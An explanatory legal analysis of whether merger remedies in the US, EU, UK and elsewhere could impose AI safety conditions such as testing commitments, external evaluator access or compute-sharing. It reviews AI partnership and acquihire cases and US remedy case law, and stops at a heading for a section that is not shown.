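# Can merger remedies carry AI safety conditions?

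## What is a merger remedy, and what is an AI safety condition?

Merger control is the branch of law under which governments examine company mergers and takeovers and step in when a deal would damage competition. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice share this work. The European Commission handles the largest deals in the European Union, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) covers the United Kingdom. An authority that objects to a deal can let the companies merge on certain conditions, called merger remedies, instead of stopping it.

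A typical remedy makes the merging companies sell a factory or license a patent. Some companies now train AI systems that could do serious harm if they went wrong or if malicious people got hold of them. When one of those companies wants to merge, the conditions of approval could in principle include a promise about safety.

### From notification to decision

According to the European Commission's *Mergers procedures*, companies whose turnover passes certain thresholds must notify the Commission of their deal and may not complete it without clearance. After notification, the Commission has 25 working days for an initial review (phase I). More than 90% of cases end there, generally without a remedy. If the Commission still has concerns, it opens an in-depth investigation (phase II) of 90 working days, which it can extend. Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria (2026), in *Merger Control 2026*,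 put the share of all notified transactions that reach phase II at 3%.

In both phases the officials are trying to answer one question, the competition test: would the deal significantly impede effective competition? The American and British versions ask whether it would substantially lessen competition. Either way, the worry is that customers will end up with higher prices, poorer products or less innovation, because two rivals have become one or because the merged company now controls something that its rivals need. (Lawyers call a merger of rivals horizontal, and a merger of supplier and customer vertical.)

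At the end of Phase II, the Commission clears the deal outright, clears it subject to remedies, or prohibits it. Prohibition is rare. *Remedies in EU Merger Control*, a guide by a professor at the University of Tokyo, counts 30 prohibitions in three decades, compared with more than 450 cases with binding remedies.

American reviews begin in much the same way but end differently. According to the FTC, the companies file with both agencies, one of which takes the case, and then wait 30 days. If that agency wants more information, it sends a "second request" for documents and data. The companies cannot close the deal until they have substantially complied and waited again, typically for another 30 days. The agency may then drop the matter, settle on agreed terms (a consent order), or ask a federal court for an injunction. It cannot block the deal itself, so the companies are free to close unless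 a court orders otherwise.

In the UK, phase 1 lasts 40 working days, according to the CMA's *Quick guide to UK merger assessment* (2025). Phase 2 lasts 24 weeks and can be extended, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). The CMA's procedural guide, *Mergers* (2025), explains that phase 1 requires only a realistic prospect of harm to competition, while phase 2 requires that harm be more likely than not. A group of independent experts makes the phase 2 decision and can prohibit the merger. The Global Legal Post reports that in May 2026 the government confirmed plans to transfer the experts' role to committees of the CMA's board, with legislation to follow.

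### Selling a business, or promising to behave

A structural remedy changes who owns what. When Bayer bought the seeds company Monsanto in 2018, it had to sell part of its business, which the chemicals group BASF bought for €7.6 billion. The buyer is meant to compete for its own profit and so replace the rivalry that the merger removed. After the sale, the authority has little more to do.

A conduct remedy (many authorities say "behavioural") governs how the merged company acts after the deal, without changing ownership. In December 2024 the CMA let Vodafone and Three, two of Britain's four mobile networks, combine in return for an eight-year programme of network investment, temporary caps on some tariffs and set terms for wholesale customers. The CMA's *Merger remedies* (2025) divides conduct remedies into "enabling" ones, which help rivals to compete, such as by giving them access to a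 key input, and "controlling" ones, such as a price cap, which limit the harm without removing its cause. Some remedies are hard to classify as structural or conduct. An exclusive, irrevocable patent licence works much like a sale, but a licence that leaves the user dependent on the owner for updates needs years of monitoring.

Authorities generally prefer sales to conduct remedies. The International Competition Network's *Merger Remedies Guide* (2016), agreed by competition authorities around the world, explains that a sale tends to need little monitoring, while a conduct remedy may require a company to act against its commercial interest, which gives it a motive to cheat. This preference matters for AI safety because a promise to test models or admit evaluators is a conduct remedy.

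The merging companies usually propose the terms. In the EU, the Commission may give informal guidance, but the companies must submit an adequate remedy themselves, normally by working day 65 in phase II. The Commission then often runs a market test, asking customers, competitors and suppliers whether the offer would work. In the UK, the CMA cannot impose a remedy in phase 1 if the companies offer none, but in phase 2 it can either accept undertakings from them or write an order itself. American agencies negotiate with the companies and can sue if they don't reach an agreement.

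When an authority clears a merger with a conduct remedy, a monitoring trustee often checks that the company complies. The trustee is an independent person or firm that reports to the authority. The merged company pays the trustee but cannot instruct or dismiss it. According to the International Competition Network, authorities typically choose trustees with a background in auditing or financial analysis, such as accounting firms and investment banks. That background suits price caps and asset sales, but it doesn't obviously prepare a trustee to judge whether a language model could help someone build a weapon.

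If the company breaks its promise, the consequences depend on the country. The authority, or a court, may order it to comply, fine it or replace the failed measures with new ones. Some regimes allow the authority to withdraw its approval in the most serious cases. In the UK, if a company does not fulfil its phase 1 undertakings, the CMA can impose an order that it could not have imposed at the outset.

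Conduct terms are common worldwide, and much less so in the three regimes described above. A&O Shearman's *Back on track*, a law firm's survey of merger control in many jurisdictions, counts 95 conditional clearances in 2025, up by more than 30% on the year before. Conduct terms featured in 57% of them, either alone or alongside a sale. But break the numbers down and the picture changes:

| Authority | Conditional clearances, 2025 | Of which with conduct terms |
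|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 3 |
| European Commission | 9 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 1 |
| China | 5 | 4 |
| All jurisdictions surveyed | 95 | about 54 |

Across the United States, the EU and the UK, only five of 25 conditional clearances included any promise about conduct. *Beyond Divestitures* (Terra, Travers and Zhu, 2026) reports that American agencies are again willing to settle and that new guidance from the UK's CMA leaves more room for conduct terms. The European Commission has moved less. By the paper's count, all 20 deals it has cleared with remedies since 2024 involved a structural solution.

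### Three kinds of AI safety condition

"AI safety" has many meanings, but a merger condition needs a narrow one so that the company knows what it has agreed to. Here it means reducing the risk that an AI system causes serious harm, whether because someone misuses it (to write malware, for example) or because it acts in ways its makers did not intend. Privacy, copyright and bias in hiring software fall outside this definition unless they lead to harm that serious. An AI safety condition is a merger condition meant to reduce this risk. It could take at least three forms, which are illustrated below with invented wording.

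The simplest AI safety condition is a safety commitment, in which the merged company promises to do something itself, such as maintain a safety team or test new models for dangerous abilities. In an order, it might read: "The Company shall not release a Covered Model until it has completed the tests in Annex A and sent the results to the Authority."

An external evaluator is a body outside the company that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. The argument for giving it access is that a company that tests its own models is judging its own work. A condition might read, "At least 30 days before it releases a Covered Model, the Company shall give the Evaluator the access that it needs to run its own tests." The monitoring trustee has a separate role, which is to report on whether the company has obeyed the order. The evaluator reports on the model itself, which might turn out to be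 dangerous even if the company has fully obeyed the order.

A compute-sharing term requires a company to share compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Safety researchers outside the big companies may struggle to afford enough of it to study the most capable systems. Such a term might read, "Each year the Company shall make 1% of its AI computing capacity available, free of charge, to independent safety researchers whom the Authority has approved."

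Compute-sharing is the AI safety condition closest to an existing merger remedy, the access remedy, under which a merged company must keep supplying its competitors with something they need. But giving compute to rival AI companies might restore competition without improving safety, and might even help another developer build a dangerous model sooner. Whether the term is a safety condition depends on who receives the compute and what they use it for. The CMA expects access remedies to specify quality, technical parameters, service levels and the basis of the price, and to work best when the product is stable and capacity is not short. Compute is a difficult fit because AI chips date quickly and buyers often cannot get as many as they want.

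Neither A&O Shearman's review of 2025 nor the June 2026 overview by Terra and colleagues mentions a competition authority imposing an AI safety condition. This is weak evidence that no such condition existed by December 2026, because both are short briefings for companies planning deals, neither covers the second half of 2026, and both could easily have missed a clause deep in one country's decision. If such a condition did exist, it had not become a familiar part of merger practice.

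### Why ask during a merger?

Merger remedies are an attractive way to impose AI safety conditions because a merger review gives the government leverage. Usually, a government that wants an AI company to accept outside testing must pass a law or rely on goodwill. During a review, the company wants the government's approval quickly, because financing offers expire, staff get nervous, and a phase II investigation means months of document requests. A modest safety promise may seem minor compared with a long delay. Merger control also already has officials who can demand internal documents, trustees who can report on compliance, and penalties for breaches.

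The way authorities count costs also makes AI safety conditions somewhat easier to justify. When the CMA assesses whether a remedy is proportionate, it gives considerably less weight to costs borne by the merging companies than to those borne by others, because the companies can abandon the deal. On that reasoning, the expense of a testing programme would be a weak objection.

The deadline also constrains the authority. A phase 1 remedy in the UK has to be clear-cut, which means there is no material doubt that it will work and it is simple enough to settle in the time available. The companies and the CMA now have ten working days after the phase 1 decision to submit and consider an offer, and reforms that ministers confirmed in May 2026 would extend that to 20. When Getty Images, which licenses photographs, proposed to buy its competitor Shutterstock, the CMA rejected what it called a complex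 package offered at a late stage and sent the deal to phase 2. AI safety conditions have no agreed standard form yet, so one first proposed in the last fortnight of a review would probably be rejected too. A company that wanted to offer one would have to raise it early, perhaps before notification.

An authority may also have leverage over a company that it has no right to use. The CMA can accept or impose a remedy only where it has found a competition concern, and the European Commission has told a court that it may not use remedies for "engineering markets or economic planning". Such limits are stricter in some regimes than in others, but under all of them a company's willingness to sign an AI safety condition does not by itself make it a lawful remedy.

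### Cloudco buys Labco

An invented deal involving two companies, Cloudco and Labco, illustrates the problem. Cloudco is one of the world's largest cloud providers. It rents compute to thousands of businesses and also trains its own general-purpose AI models. Labco is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. It rents nearly all of its compute from Cloudco and sells its models to the business customers Cloudco is trying to win. Two other frontier labs also rent much of their compute from Cloudco.

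Suppose Cloudco agrees to buy all of Labco for $80 billion. Both companies have large sales in the United States, the EU and the UK. Labco has published a safety policy and lets an external evaluator test its models before release, but it does so voluntarily, and a new owner could end the arrangement with a month's notice.

A competition official would quickly see two problems. Cloudco's models would no longer compete with Labco's for customers, and Cloudco would have a new reason to overcharge the other two labs for compute or to make them wait for it. The usual remedy for the first problem would be for Cloudco to sell its own model business. For the second, Cloudco would promise to keep supplying the other labs on the terms it gives Labco. With both remedies in place, Cloudco could still send the evaluator away a month after the deal closes.

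## Which AI deals can a competition authority review?

A competition authority can attach a condition to a deal only if the deal raises a competition concern and counts as a merger that the authority has the power to review. Lawyers call this power jurisdiction. If the deal fails either test, the companies can go ahead without promising anything.

Competition authorities could clearly review Cloudco's purchase of Labco, because it is a takeover of a large company. But Cloudco could instead lend Labco $4 billion, convertible into non-voting shares, and sign a long contract to supply it with compute. Or it could hire Labco's researchers and license its models without buying the company (an acquihire). Either deal could give Cloudco much of what it wanted, and the authorities might lack jurisdiction to review it.

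Many of the biggest AI deals take one of these forms. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, counts eight deals between AI companies and large technology companies that authorities in four jurisdictions have examined since late 2023, nearly all of which fell outside merger law.

### Minority stakes and compute contracts

British law has an unusually wide definition of a merger. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes the three levels of control that the law recognises. A controlling interest means outright voting control. De facto control is the ability to determine a company's commercial policy without outright voting control. Material influence is the ability to sway that policy, for instance by vetoing proposals, but not to dictate it. Acquiring any of the three can create a merger, and so can moving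 up from one level to the next.

The deal also needs a big enough connection with the UK. In the Mistral and Anthropic cases below, that meant either the target's UK turnover exceeded £70 million, or the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK and the deal added to their share. If the deal has already gone through, the CMA normally has four months to send it to phase 2, counted from completion or from when it learned the material facts, whichever is later.

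The easiest case was Microsoft's 2024 investment of €15 million in Mistral, a French developer. The investment would convert into less than 1% of Mistral's shares, so the CMA looked for other sources of influence. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA accepts that a compute contract can give a supplier material influence over a lab if it makes the lab dependent on that supplier. An exclusive contract might do that, as might one that restricts how the lab sells its technology. The CMA found no merger, because Microsoft supplied only a modest part of Mistral's contracted compute and Mistral could distribute its models through other companies.

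Google had a bigger position in Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, Google held non-voting shares and convertible debt, supplied compute, distributed Anthropic's models and had a right to be consulted on significant business issues. The compute and distribution contracts were not exclusive. After reading a large volume of internal documents, the CMA concluded that Google had no material influence. When companies don't have to notify an authority, it can take a long time to find out what a partnership contains. Some of Google's rights were in a side letter from October 2022, and the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon.

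Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, convertible into non-voting shares, and had become its primary cloud provider for certain workloads. The CMA did not decide whether this gave Amazon material influence over Anthropic. It found in *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* that the deal was too small to review, because Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million and the two companies did not together reach a 25% share of supply of any goods or services. A successful lab can quickly outgrow such thresholds, but its growth does not reopen the time limit for reviewing an old investment.

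### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA came closest to jurisdiction over a partnership in the case of Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier of compute, and held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property. The CMA believed that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and Microsoft agreed.

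That influence could have made the 2019 investment a merger. The CMA did not investigate at the time because the AI sector was young and OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK. By the time OpenAI became important, the deadline for investigating had passed. So when the CMA opened an investigation in December 2023, it had to decide the harder question of whether Microsoft's influence had since grown into de facto control.

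The brief dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that November prompted the review. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and OpenAI reinstated him within days. The CMA decided that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver". OpenAI's board had given Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign on their own initiative.

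The evidence on compute was stronger. The CMA found that Microsoft could use compute to exert a high degree of influence over OpenAI. But in January 2025, while the investigation was still open, the companies loosened their contract. Microsoft kept exclusivity over OpenAI's API workloads (the traffic from outside developers who build on its models), but now had only a right of first refusal on most new capacity. Microsoft also let OpenAI build data centres with other partners. By then, OpenAI had also raised money from other investors. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's commercial policy, and that there was therefore no new merger to review. It said expressly that this decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

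Vaithyanathan argues that OpenAI still depended on Microsoft, though in a different way, and notes that Microsoft disclosed a stake of about 27% after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025. The CMA linked the January changes to OpenAI's demand for compute, and its published decision contains no finding that the companies made them to escape review, although the timing does look convenient.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, also concluded that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, though for a different reason. German law requires only "material competitive influence", and the authority's *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* dates Microsoft's influence to 2019, or 2021 at the latest. But the German threshold for high-value deals also requires the target to have substantial operations in Germany, and OpenAI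 had none until 2023. The authority saw no further increase in Microsoft's influence from then on, so it had no later change to review.

The European Commission applies a stricter test than either, because EU merger law requires control. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said a review had found no lasting control by Microsoft over OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *EU regulators eye potential anti-competitive effects of Microsoft's OpenAI partnership*. The Commission then turned to whether exclusivity clauses in the contract might harm competitors, a question for the law on anticompetitive conduct.

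### Four authorities and one acquihire

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, a chatbot start-up, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Inflection remained a separate company. The authorities in the UK, Germany, the EU and Brazil concluded that the deal was in substance an acquisition, but only two of them could review it.

In *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, the CMA reasoned that a merger needs two "enterprises", and that an enterprise can be a group of people whose know-how lets a business activity continue. AI technology goes out of date quickly without the team that develops it, so the team is the core of the business. The CMA added that hiring such a team might be enough to meet this requirement, even without other assets.

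To establish jurisdiction, the CMA then measured visits to chatbot websites. It counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, and that put the combined UK share above 25%. Microsoft had held this influence for too long for the CMA to review it as a merger, but it still helped bring a different deal under review.

The competition case was weak, though. Pi had a very small share of visits and had struggled to keep its users. Competitors did not see its selling point, emotional intelligence, as a serious threat, and they could easily copy many of the features Inflection was developing. The CMA cleared the deal in phase 1 without conditions.

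The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) describes Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a de facto takeover worth more than €400 million, the German threshold for reviewing high-value deals. The authority dropped the case because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users.

The EU's difficulty was procedural. Inflection was too small to meet the Commission's turnover thresholds, but EU law lets national authorities refer smaller deals to it, and seven countries did. Then, on 3 September 2024, the EU's highest court ruled on the purchase of Grail, which develops cancer tests, by Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines. According to the Court of Justice's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), the Commission may not accept a referral from a national authority that lacks the power to examine the deal under its own law. MLex's *Microsoft-Inflection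 deal to escape EU review despite national requests* (2024) reports that all seven countries withdrew their requests, although the Commission still considered the hiring a merger under EU law.

The ruling left the European Commission one way to review deals that fall below national merger thresholds, which is a referral from a national authority with the power to call in such deals. Italy made such a referral for Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software manages computing resources for AI. The law firm WSGR reported in January 2026 that an appeal over the Commission's review was pending. It also reported that Olivier Guersent, as departing head of the Commission's competition department, had said the Commission was pushing national authorities to use their call-in powers.

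Brazil's competition authority, CADE, can also order companies to notify it of deals that fall below its turnover thresholds. Inflection's turnover was too low to require notification of its deal with Microsoft, but CADE's tribunal ordered it on 13 May 2026 under Article 88(7) of the competition law. José Levi, the commissioner in charge of the case, observed that an AI start-up's main assets are often its intellectual property and skilled staff. CADE cleared the deal without restrictions in July, as Baumert (2026) reports in *Brazil clears Microsoft-Inflection AI deal after Tribunal required notification*.

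By then Inflection's former staff had been at Microsoft for more than two years. A call-in this late gives an authority jurisdiction but little of the leverage it has while a company is waiting for permission to close. CADE seems to have recognized this problem. On the same day in May, it dismissed its case on Google's hiring and licensing deal with Character.AI, another chatbot company, partly because so much time had passed. It stressed that the dismissal did not automatically approve future acquihires, and opened inquiries into Google's deals with Windsurf and Hume AI.

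CADE also dismissed the Microsoft/Mistral case, where the stake was below 5%, and the Nvidia/Run:ai case, where the target did not operate in Brazil. It closed its inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic in September 2026, according to InfoMoney's *Cade arquiva investigação sobre parceria Amazon-Anthropic para IA generativa* (2026). Correio do Povo's *Cade arquiva investigação sobre parceria Amazon-Anthropic para desenvolvimento de IA generativa* reports that the commissioner in charge had found that the companies had no duty to notify.

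A timely call-in can lead to remedies even when a deal falls below the authority's thresholds. A&O Shearman's *Facing Hurdles* (2026) describes how the Chinese authority called in two such technology deals in 2025, Synopsys/Ansys and Keysight/Spirent. Both ended with remedies agreed across several jurisdictions. However, each was an ordinary takeover of a whole company. A call-in power lets an authority review a deal whose target has too little local turnover, but not an investment that confers no control.

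### When is a contract an acquisition in the United States?

American law separates two questions that the European regimes largely combine. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act determines which deals companies must report to the agencies in advance. Section 7 of the Clayton Act determines which acquisitions are illegal, and an agency can sue under it even if the deal did not have to be reported. Both laws cover acquisitions of stock or assets, so they can apply to a minority shareholding that doesn't give the investor control. It is less clear whether they cover an acquihire, because employees are not assets that one company can sell to another.

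In early 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to hand over details of their AI investments and partnerships, and in January 2025 it published a staff report on the deals between the largest cloud providers and AI developers. According to WSGR, one section set out the partnerships' "potential implications". Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chair, dissented from that section and warned against "headlong regulation" of AI. As a study, the report imposed no obligations.

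Ferguson has since shown more interest in acquihires. In a January 2026 interview reported in *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (Sokler, Barron and colleagues, 2026), he said that the FTC was "beginning to look very closely at how these things work" and might issue guidance. He saw no single rule for when a hiring deal becomes an acquisition that the companies must report. Three Democratic senators went further and urged the agencies to "block or reverse" acquihires that function as mergers. Vaithyanathan notes that the Senate has also asked Nvidia for information about its licensing deal with Groq, a chip company. That request is not a merger review and gives neither agency any power over the deal.

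The closest thing to a court test is the FTC's case over a deal between two property websites, Zillow and Redfin. The FTC alleges that Zillow paid Redfin $100 million, plus continuing payments, to stop selling advertising for rental apartment buildings and to hand over customer relationships, key employees and business information. There was no formal purchase, but the FTC sued under Section 7, arguing that the contract was in effect an acquisition. McDermott's *Global M&A trends* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on 6 May 2026.

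This makes it easier to imagine a similar case against an AI acquihire, which also moves staff and know-how by contract. But the ruling is an early one, and it means only that the allegations could support a claim if the FTC proves them. The facts are also unusually stark. Redfin allegedly agreed to leave a market where it competed with Zillow, whereas AI companies have generally taken non-exclusive licences and avoided control of the start-up, as WSGR points out.

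### The large deals of 2025 and 2026

The table lists some of the largest deals from these two years that involved a frontier lab or one of its main suppliers. The figures for Nvidia/OpenAI, Meta and Google come from WSGR, which represented Scale AI. Bucco (2026) reports the Anysphere deal in *Cade libera compra da Anysphere pela SpaceX*. The table includes SpaceX because it owns the frontier lab xAI.

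| Deal | What the buyer or investor got | Known review |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia/OpenAI, announced September 2025 | An investment of up to $100 billion, tied to new compute | No US challenge by January 2026 |
| SpaceX/Anysphere, 2026 | The whole company, for shares worth $60 billion | Cleared in Brazil, July 2026 |
| Meta/Scale AI, June 2025 | 49% of the company for $14.3 billion; its chief executive joined Meta | No US challenge by January 2026 |
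| Google/Windsurf, July 2025 | Key executives, for $2.4 billion | Brazilian inquiry opened May 2026 |
| Nvidia/Groq | A technology licence | Senate request for information |

OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf, which makes AI coding tools, in a conventional takeover. The bid collapsed over Microsoft's right, under its contract with OpenAI, to access the technology. Google then hired Windsurf's executives in an acquihire.

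These five deals and the eight earlier or smaller ones described above (Microsoft with OpenAI, Mistral and Inflection; Amazon and Alphabet with Anthropic; Google with Character.AI and Hume AI; and Nvidia with Run:ai) make 13. Authorities outside the United States took jurisdiction over three of them: Inflection in the UK and Brazil, Run:ai at the European Commission, and Anysphere in Brazil. Two of the three, Run:ai and Anysphere, were purchases of a whole company.

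An authority needs more than jurisdiction to impose a condition, however, and there is no public sign that any authority found harm to competition in any of the three. On that record, no deal appears to have given an authority the power to set conditions. The two open Brazilian inquiries could still change that, as could the American agencies, which might have sued over several of the stakes and licences on the list but had not challenged any of them as of January 2026.

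## What may US agencies require?

An American agency that wanted to stop Cloudco from buying Labco would sue under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". If the agency won, a court would choose the remedy. More often the two sides would settle, and the companies can agree to more in a settlement than a court could order.

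### What a court can order after a trial

The basic rule is that an antitrust remedy is meant to restore competition, and a court in a civil case may not use it as a punishment. The Supreme Court stated this rule in *United States v. du Pont* (1961). The chemicals company du Pont owned 23% of General Motors and sold it paint and fabrics, and in 1957 the Court found that this broke Section 7. A lower court then let du Pont keep its shares if it gave up most of the votes, but in 1961 the Supreme Court ordered it to sell them all.

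In *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court applied the same rule to a much more intrusive order. Ford had bought a spark-plug factory and the Autolite brand. The trial judge ordered Ford to sell both, to stay out of spark-plug manufacture for ten years, and to buy half of its plugs from the factory for five years. The Court upheld the order. A court can therefore impose demanding conduct terms, but the terms imposed on Ford all helped the factory survive as an independent competitor.

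By the same reasoning, a judge could order Cloudco to sell its own model business and to supply compute to the other labs on fair terms. An order to keep Labco's external evaluator would be much harder to defend, because testing doesn't replace a lost competitor. The one narrow exception is an order to sell Labco, which would normally require Cloudco to preserve the business, including its safety staff and testing contracts, until a buyer took over. That protection would last only months.

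Judges sometimes prefer conduct terms to a sale. Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz* reports that a Virginia judge in a monopoly case, not a merger case, refused to break up Google's advertising technology business and ordered conduct terms instead. Those terms limit Google's ability to favour itself over competitors, so they too serve competition.

Companies can also bring their own remedy to court and ask the judge to assess the deal with that remedy in place. Ferguson (2026), in *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, complained that such late offers make mergers harder to challenge. The offers don't always work. When the publisher Penguin Random House offered a new internal bidding process to save its purchase of a competitor, the judge dismissed it as an "unenforceable promise". A voluntary safety pledge from Cloudco would have the same weakness, and it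 wouldn't answer the claim that the deal harms competition.

The FTC has long had a second route, an in-house court in which its own commissioners make the final decision and write the order. The limit on those orders comes from *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946). The FTC had banned the company from selling coats under the name Alpacuna, which suggested that they contained vicuña, an expensive wool, when they did not. The Supreme Court held that the FTC has wide discretion over remedies, and that a court should step in only if a remedy has "no reasonable relation to the unlawful practices found to exist".

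This standard is looser than restoring competition, but in a merger case the unlawful practice is the merger. Labco could have dropped its evaluator without any merger, so to justify an order about testing, the FTC would have to show that the change of ownership made the testing less likely to continue and that this was part of the harm to competition.

### What a company can agree to

Settlements leave more room. In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), black and Hispanic firefighters had sued the city over discrimination in promotions, and the city agreed to reserve some promotions for minority candidates. The firefighters' union objected that a court could not have ordered this after a trial. The Supreme Court held that this was no bar. A consent decree may go further than a court's own order if it meets three requirements:

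1. It resolves a dispute that the court has the power to hear.
2. It falls within the general scope of the case made in the complaint.
3. It furthers the objectives of the law on which the complaint rests.

A settlement with Cloudco would easily meet the first requirement, because federal courts hear claims under Section 7. The safety clause would not have to resolve the dispute by itself, as long as the whole settlement did.

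Whether it met the second would depend on how the agency wrote its complaint. If the complaint covered only the price of models and access to compute, a clause about evaluators would fall outside it. The agency could avoid this by alleging that Cloudco and Labco compete to offer safer models and that the merger would give them less reason to test. It would need evidence, such as customers who chose Labco because of its testing, or internal documents in which Cloudco's managers worry about Labco's better safety record.

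The third requirement, that the clause further the Clayton Act's objective, is the hardest to meet. That objective is competition, and the Supreme Court refused to trade competition for public safety in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) or for wider social benefits in *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963). A clause that makes a catastrophe less likely is good for the public, but it furthers the Act's objective only if it preserves something that competition would otherwise have delivered.

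Whether agencies may require compute-sharing depends on who receives the compute. They could require a company to supply rival labs, and they accept similar terms. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) describes a settlement that required continued supply to Boeing's competitors after Boeing bought Spirit AeroSystems, which makes aircraft parts. Agencies probably could not require free compute for safety researchers, because it would help no competitor.

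These three requirements bind courts. When the FTC settles a case in-house, no judge enters the order, and the companies waive their right to challenge it. The conditions in such a settlement therefore depend largely on how the commissioners see their own powers.

### The FTC's refusal in Google/DoubleClick

The commissioners took a narrow view in 2007, when Google wanted to buy DoubleClick, whose software placed and tracked online advertisements. Critics urged the FTC to oppose the deal because the combined company could exploit two sets of data about people's behaviour online. The FTC closed its investigation by four votes to one. According to the FTC's *Statement of Federal Trade Commission Concerning Google/DoubleClick*, the sole purpose of federal merger review is to identify and remedy harm to competition, and the commission had no legal authority to require "conditions to this merger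 that do not relate to antitrust". It put privacy in the same category as earlier requests to intervene over jobs and the environment. (The Federal Communications Commission, which reviews telecoms mergers under a public-interest test, has wider powers.)

The commissioners also objected on practical grounds that privacy rules for just one company could damage competition in a fast-changing industry. The objection applies equally to AI safety. If Labco alone had to wait 30 days for an evaluator to finish, some of its customers might move to a lab that didn't have to wait.

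The FTC did consider whether the merger would harm privacy as a "non-price" attribute, meaning something other than price on which companies compete, but concluded that the evidence did not support this. By that reasoning, a condition about privacy or safety would relate to antitrust if the merger weakened competition on privacy or safety.

Pamela Jones Harbour, the only commissioner to dissent, thought the majority had misjudged where the market was heading. She believed the combined data could give Google lasting power over online advertising, and that closing the case without conditions left competition and privacy unprotected.

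Later commissioners can depart from the 2007 statement because it is not a court ruling. The statement also concerns what the FTC may require from a company, which is not quite the same as what it may accept.

### The political conditions in Omnicom/IPG

In 2025 the FTC accepted conditions about politics on Omnicom's proposed $13.5 billion purchase of the Interpublic Group (IPG). Both companies buy advertising space for other companies, and they were the third- and fourth-largest of six global advertising groups.

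The FTC's theory of harm, set out in its *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), was coordination among advertising agencies. The FTC alleged that agencies had worked together, partly through industry associations, to keep advertisements off certain websites and apps. An agency that avoids a popular site on its own gives up an audience that its competitors can still reach, but if they all avoid the site, none is at a disadvantage. The FTC argued that a merger leaving five large groups instead of six would make it easier to agree on a boycott, watch for defectors and punish them. A boycott would reduce publishers' revenue and leave readers with fewer publications.

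Most of this is conventional. Companies can collude more easily when there are fewer of them, and Ferguson cited a 1989 case, *FTC v. Elders Grain*, in which an appeals court upheld an injunction against another merger that cut the number of significant competitors from six to five. The subject of the alleged collusion was unusual. Ferguson pointed to the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, a defunct industry group that both companies had helped to found. A congressional investigation had accused the group of organising boycotts of media whose views it disliked. Ferguson took no position on whether it had broken the law.

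The terms published in June 2025 run for ten years. They forbid Omnicom to do any of the following, either alone or with other companies:

- steer its clients' spending towards or away from a publisher because of political or ideological viewpoints;
- refuse, for the same reason, a client's request to advertise with a publisher;
- turn away an advertiser because of its politics;
- create or use "exclusion lists" that sort publishers by their politics.

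Clients can still decide where their advertisements appear, and Omnicom can apply lists that clients create on their own initiative. Omnicom must also file compliance reports and cooperate with any FTC investigation of the industry.

Ferguson called this "a rare instance" in which a conduct remedy was appropriate. He argued the FTC was well prepared to police it because investigations of the industry were already under way and publishers had a strong incentive to complain. He also hoped the conditions would encourage other advertising firms to adopt similar practices, an aim that goes beyond repairing the harm from one merger.

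In September the commissioners approved a final order by two votes to none, with one recusal. In response to public comments, the FTC had clarified the order's scope and added a compliance monitor, although Ferguson had earlier been confident that the commission could monitor compliance itself. Under the order, Omnicom can deny advertising to a publisher on political grounds only at a client's "express and individualized direction".

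Public Knowledge (2025), an advocacy group, had urged the FTC to drop its consent order with Omnicom. It argued that choosing where to advertise is a form of expression, so an order that targets choices based on viewpoint violates the First Amendment. It also argued that Omnicom's consent did not cure the violation, because the government may not require a company to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it could lawfully refuse to grant.

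The group also saw no link between the condition and the harm. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Supreme Court required an "essential nexus" between a condition on a building permit and the harm the permit system exists to prevent. The FTC had alleged coordination between advertising agencies, but its order covered decisions Omnicom made alone. According to Public Knowledge, the order did nothing about fees, rebates or service quality, where the merger might actually hurt customers.

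Ferguson had answered the free-speech objection when the FTC published the June terms. He wrote that nobody would have to advertise anywhere against their will, and that the order prohibited only collusion and ready-made exclusion lists. The terms are broader than that, since Omnicom could break them without talking to anyone. A better defence is that American courts let the FTC forbid some lawful conduct close to a violation, to stop a company from repeating the violation (lawyers call this "fencing in"). Because Omnicom consented, the FTC did not have to make that argument to a judge.

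### Could the FTC justify a safety clause in the same way?

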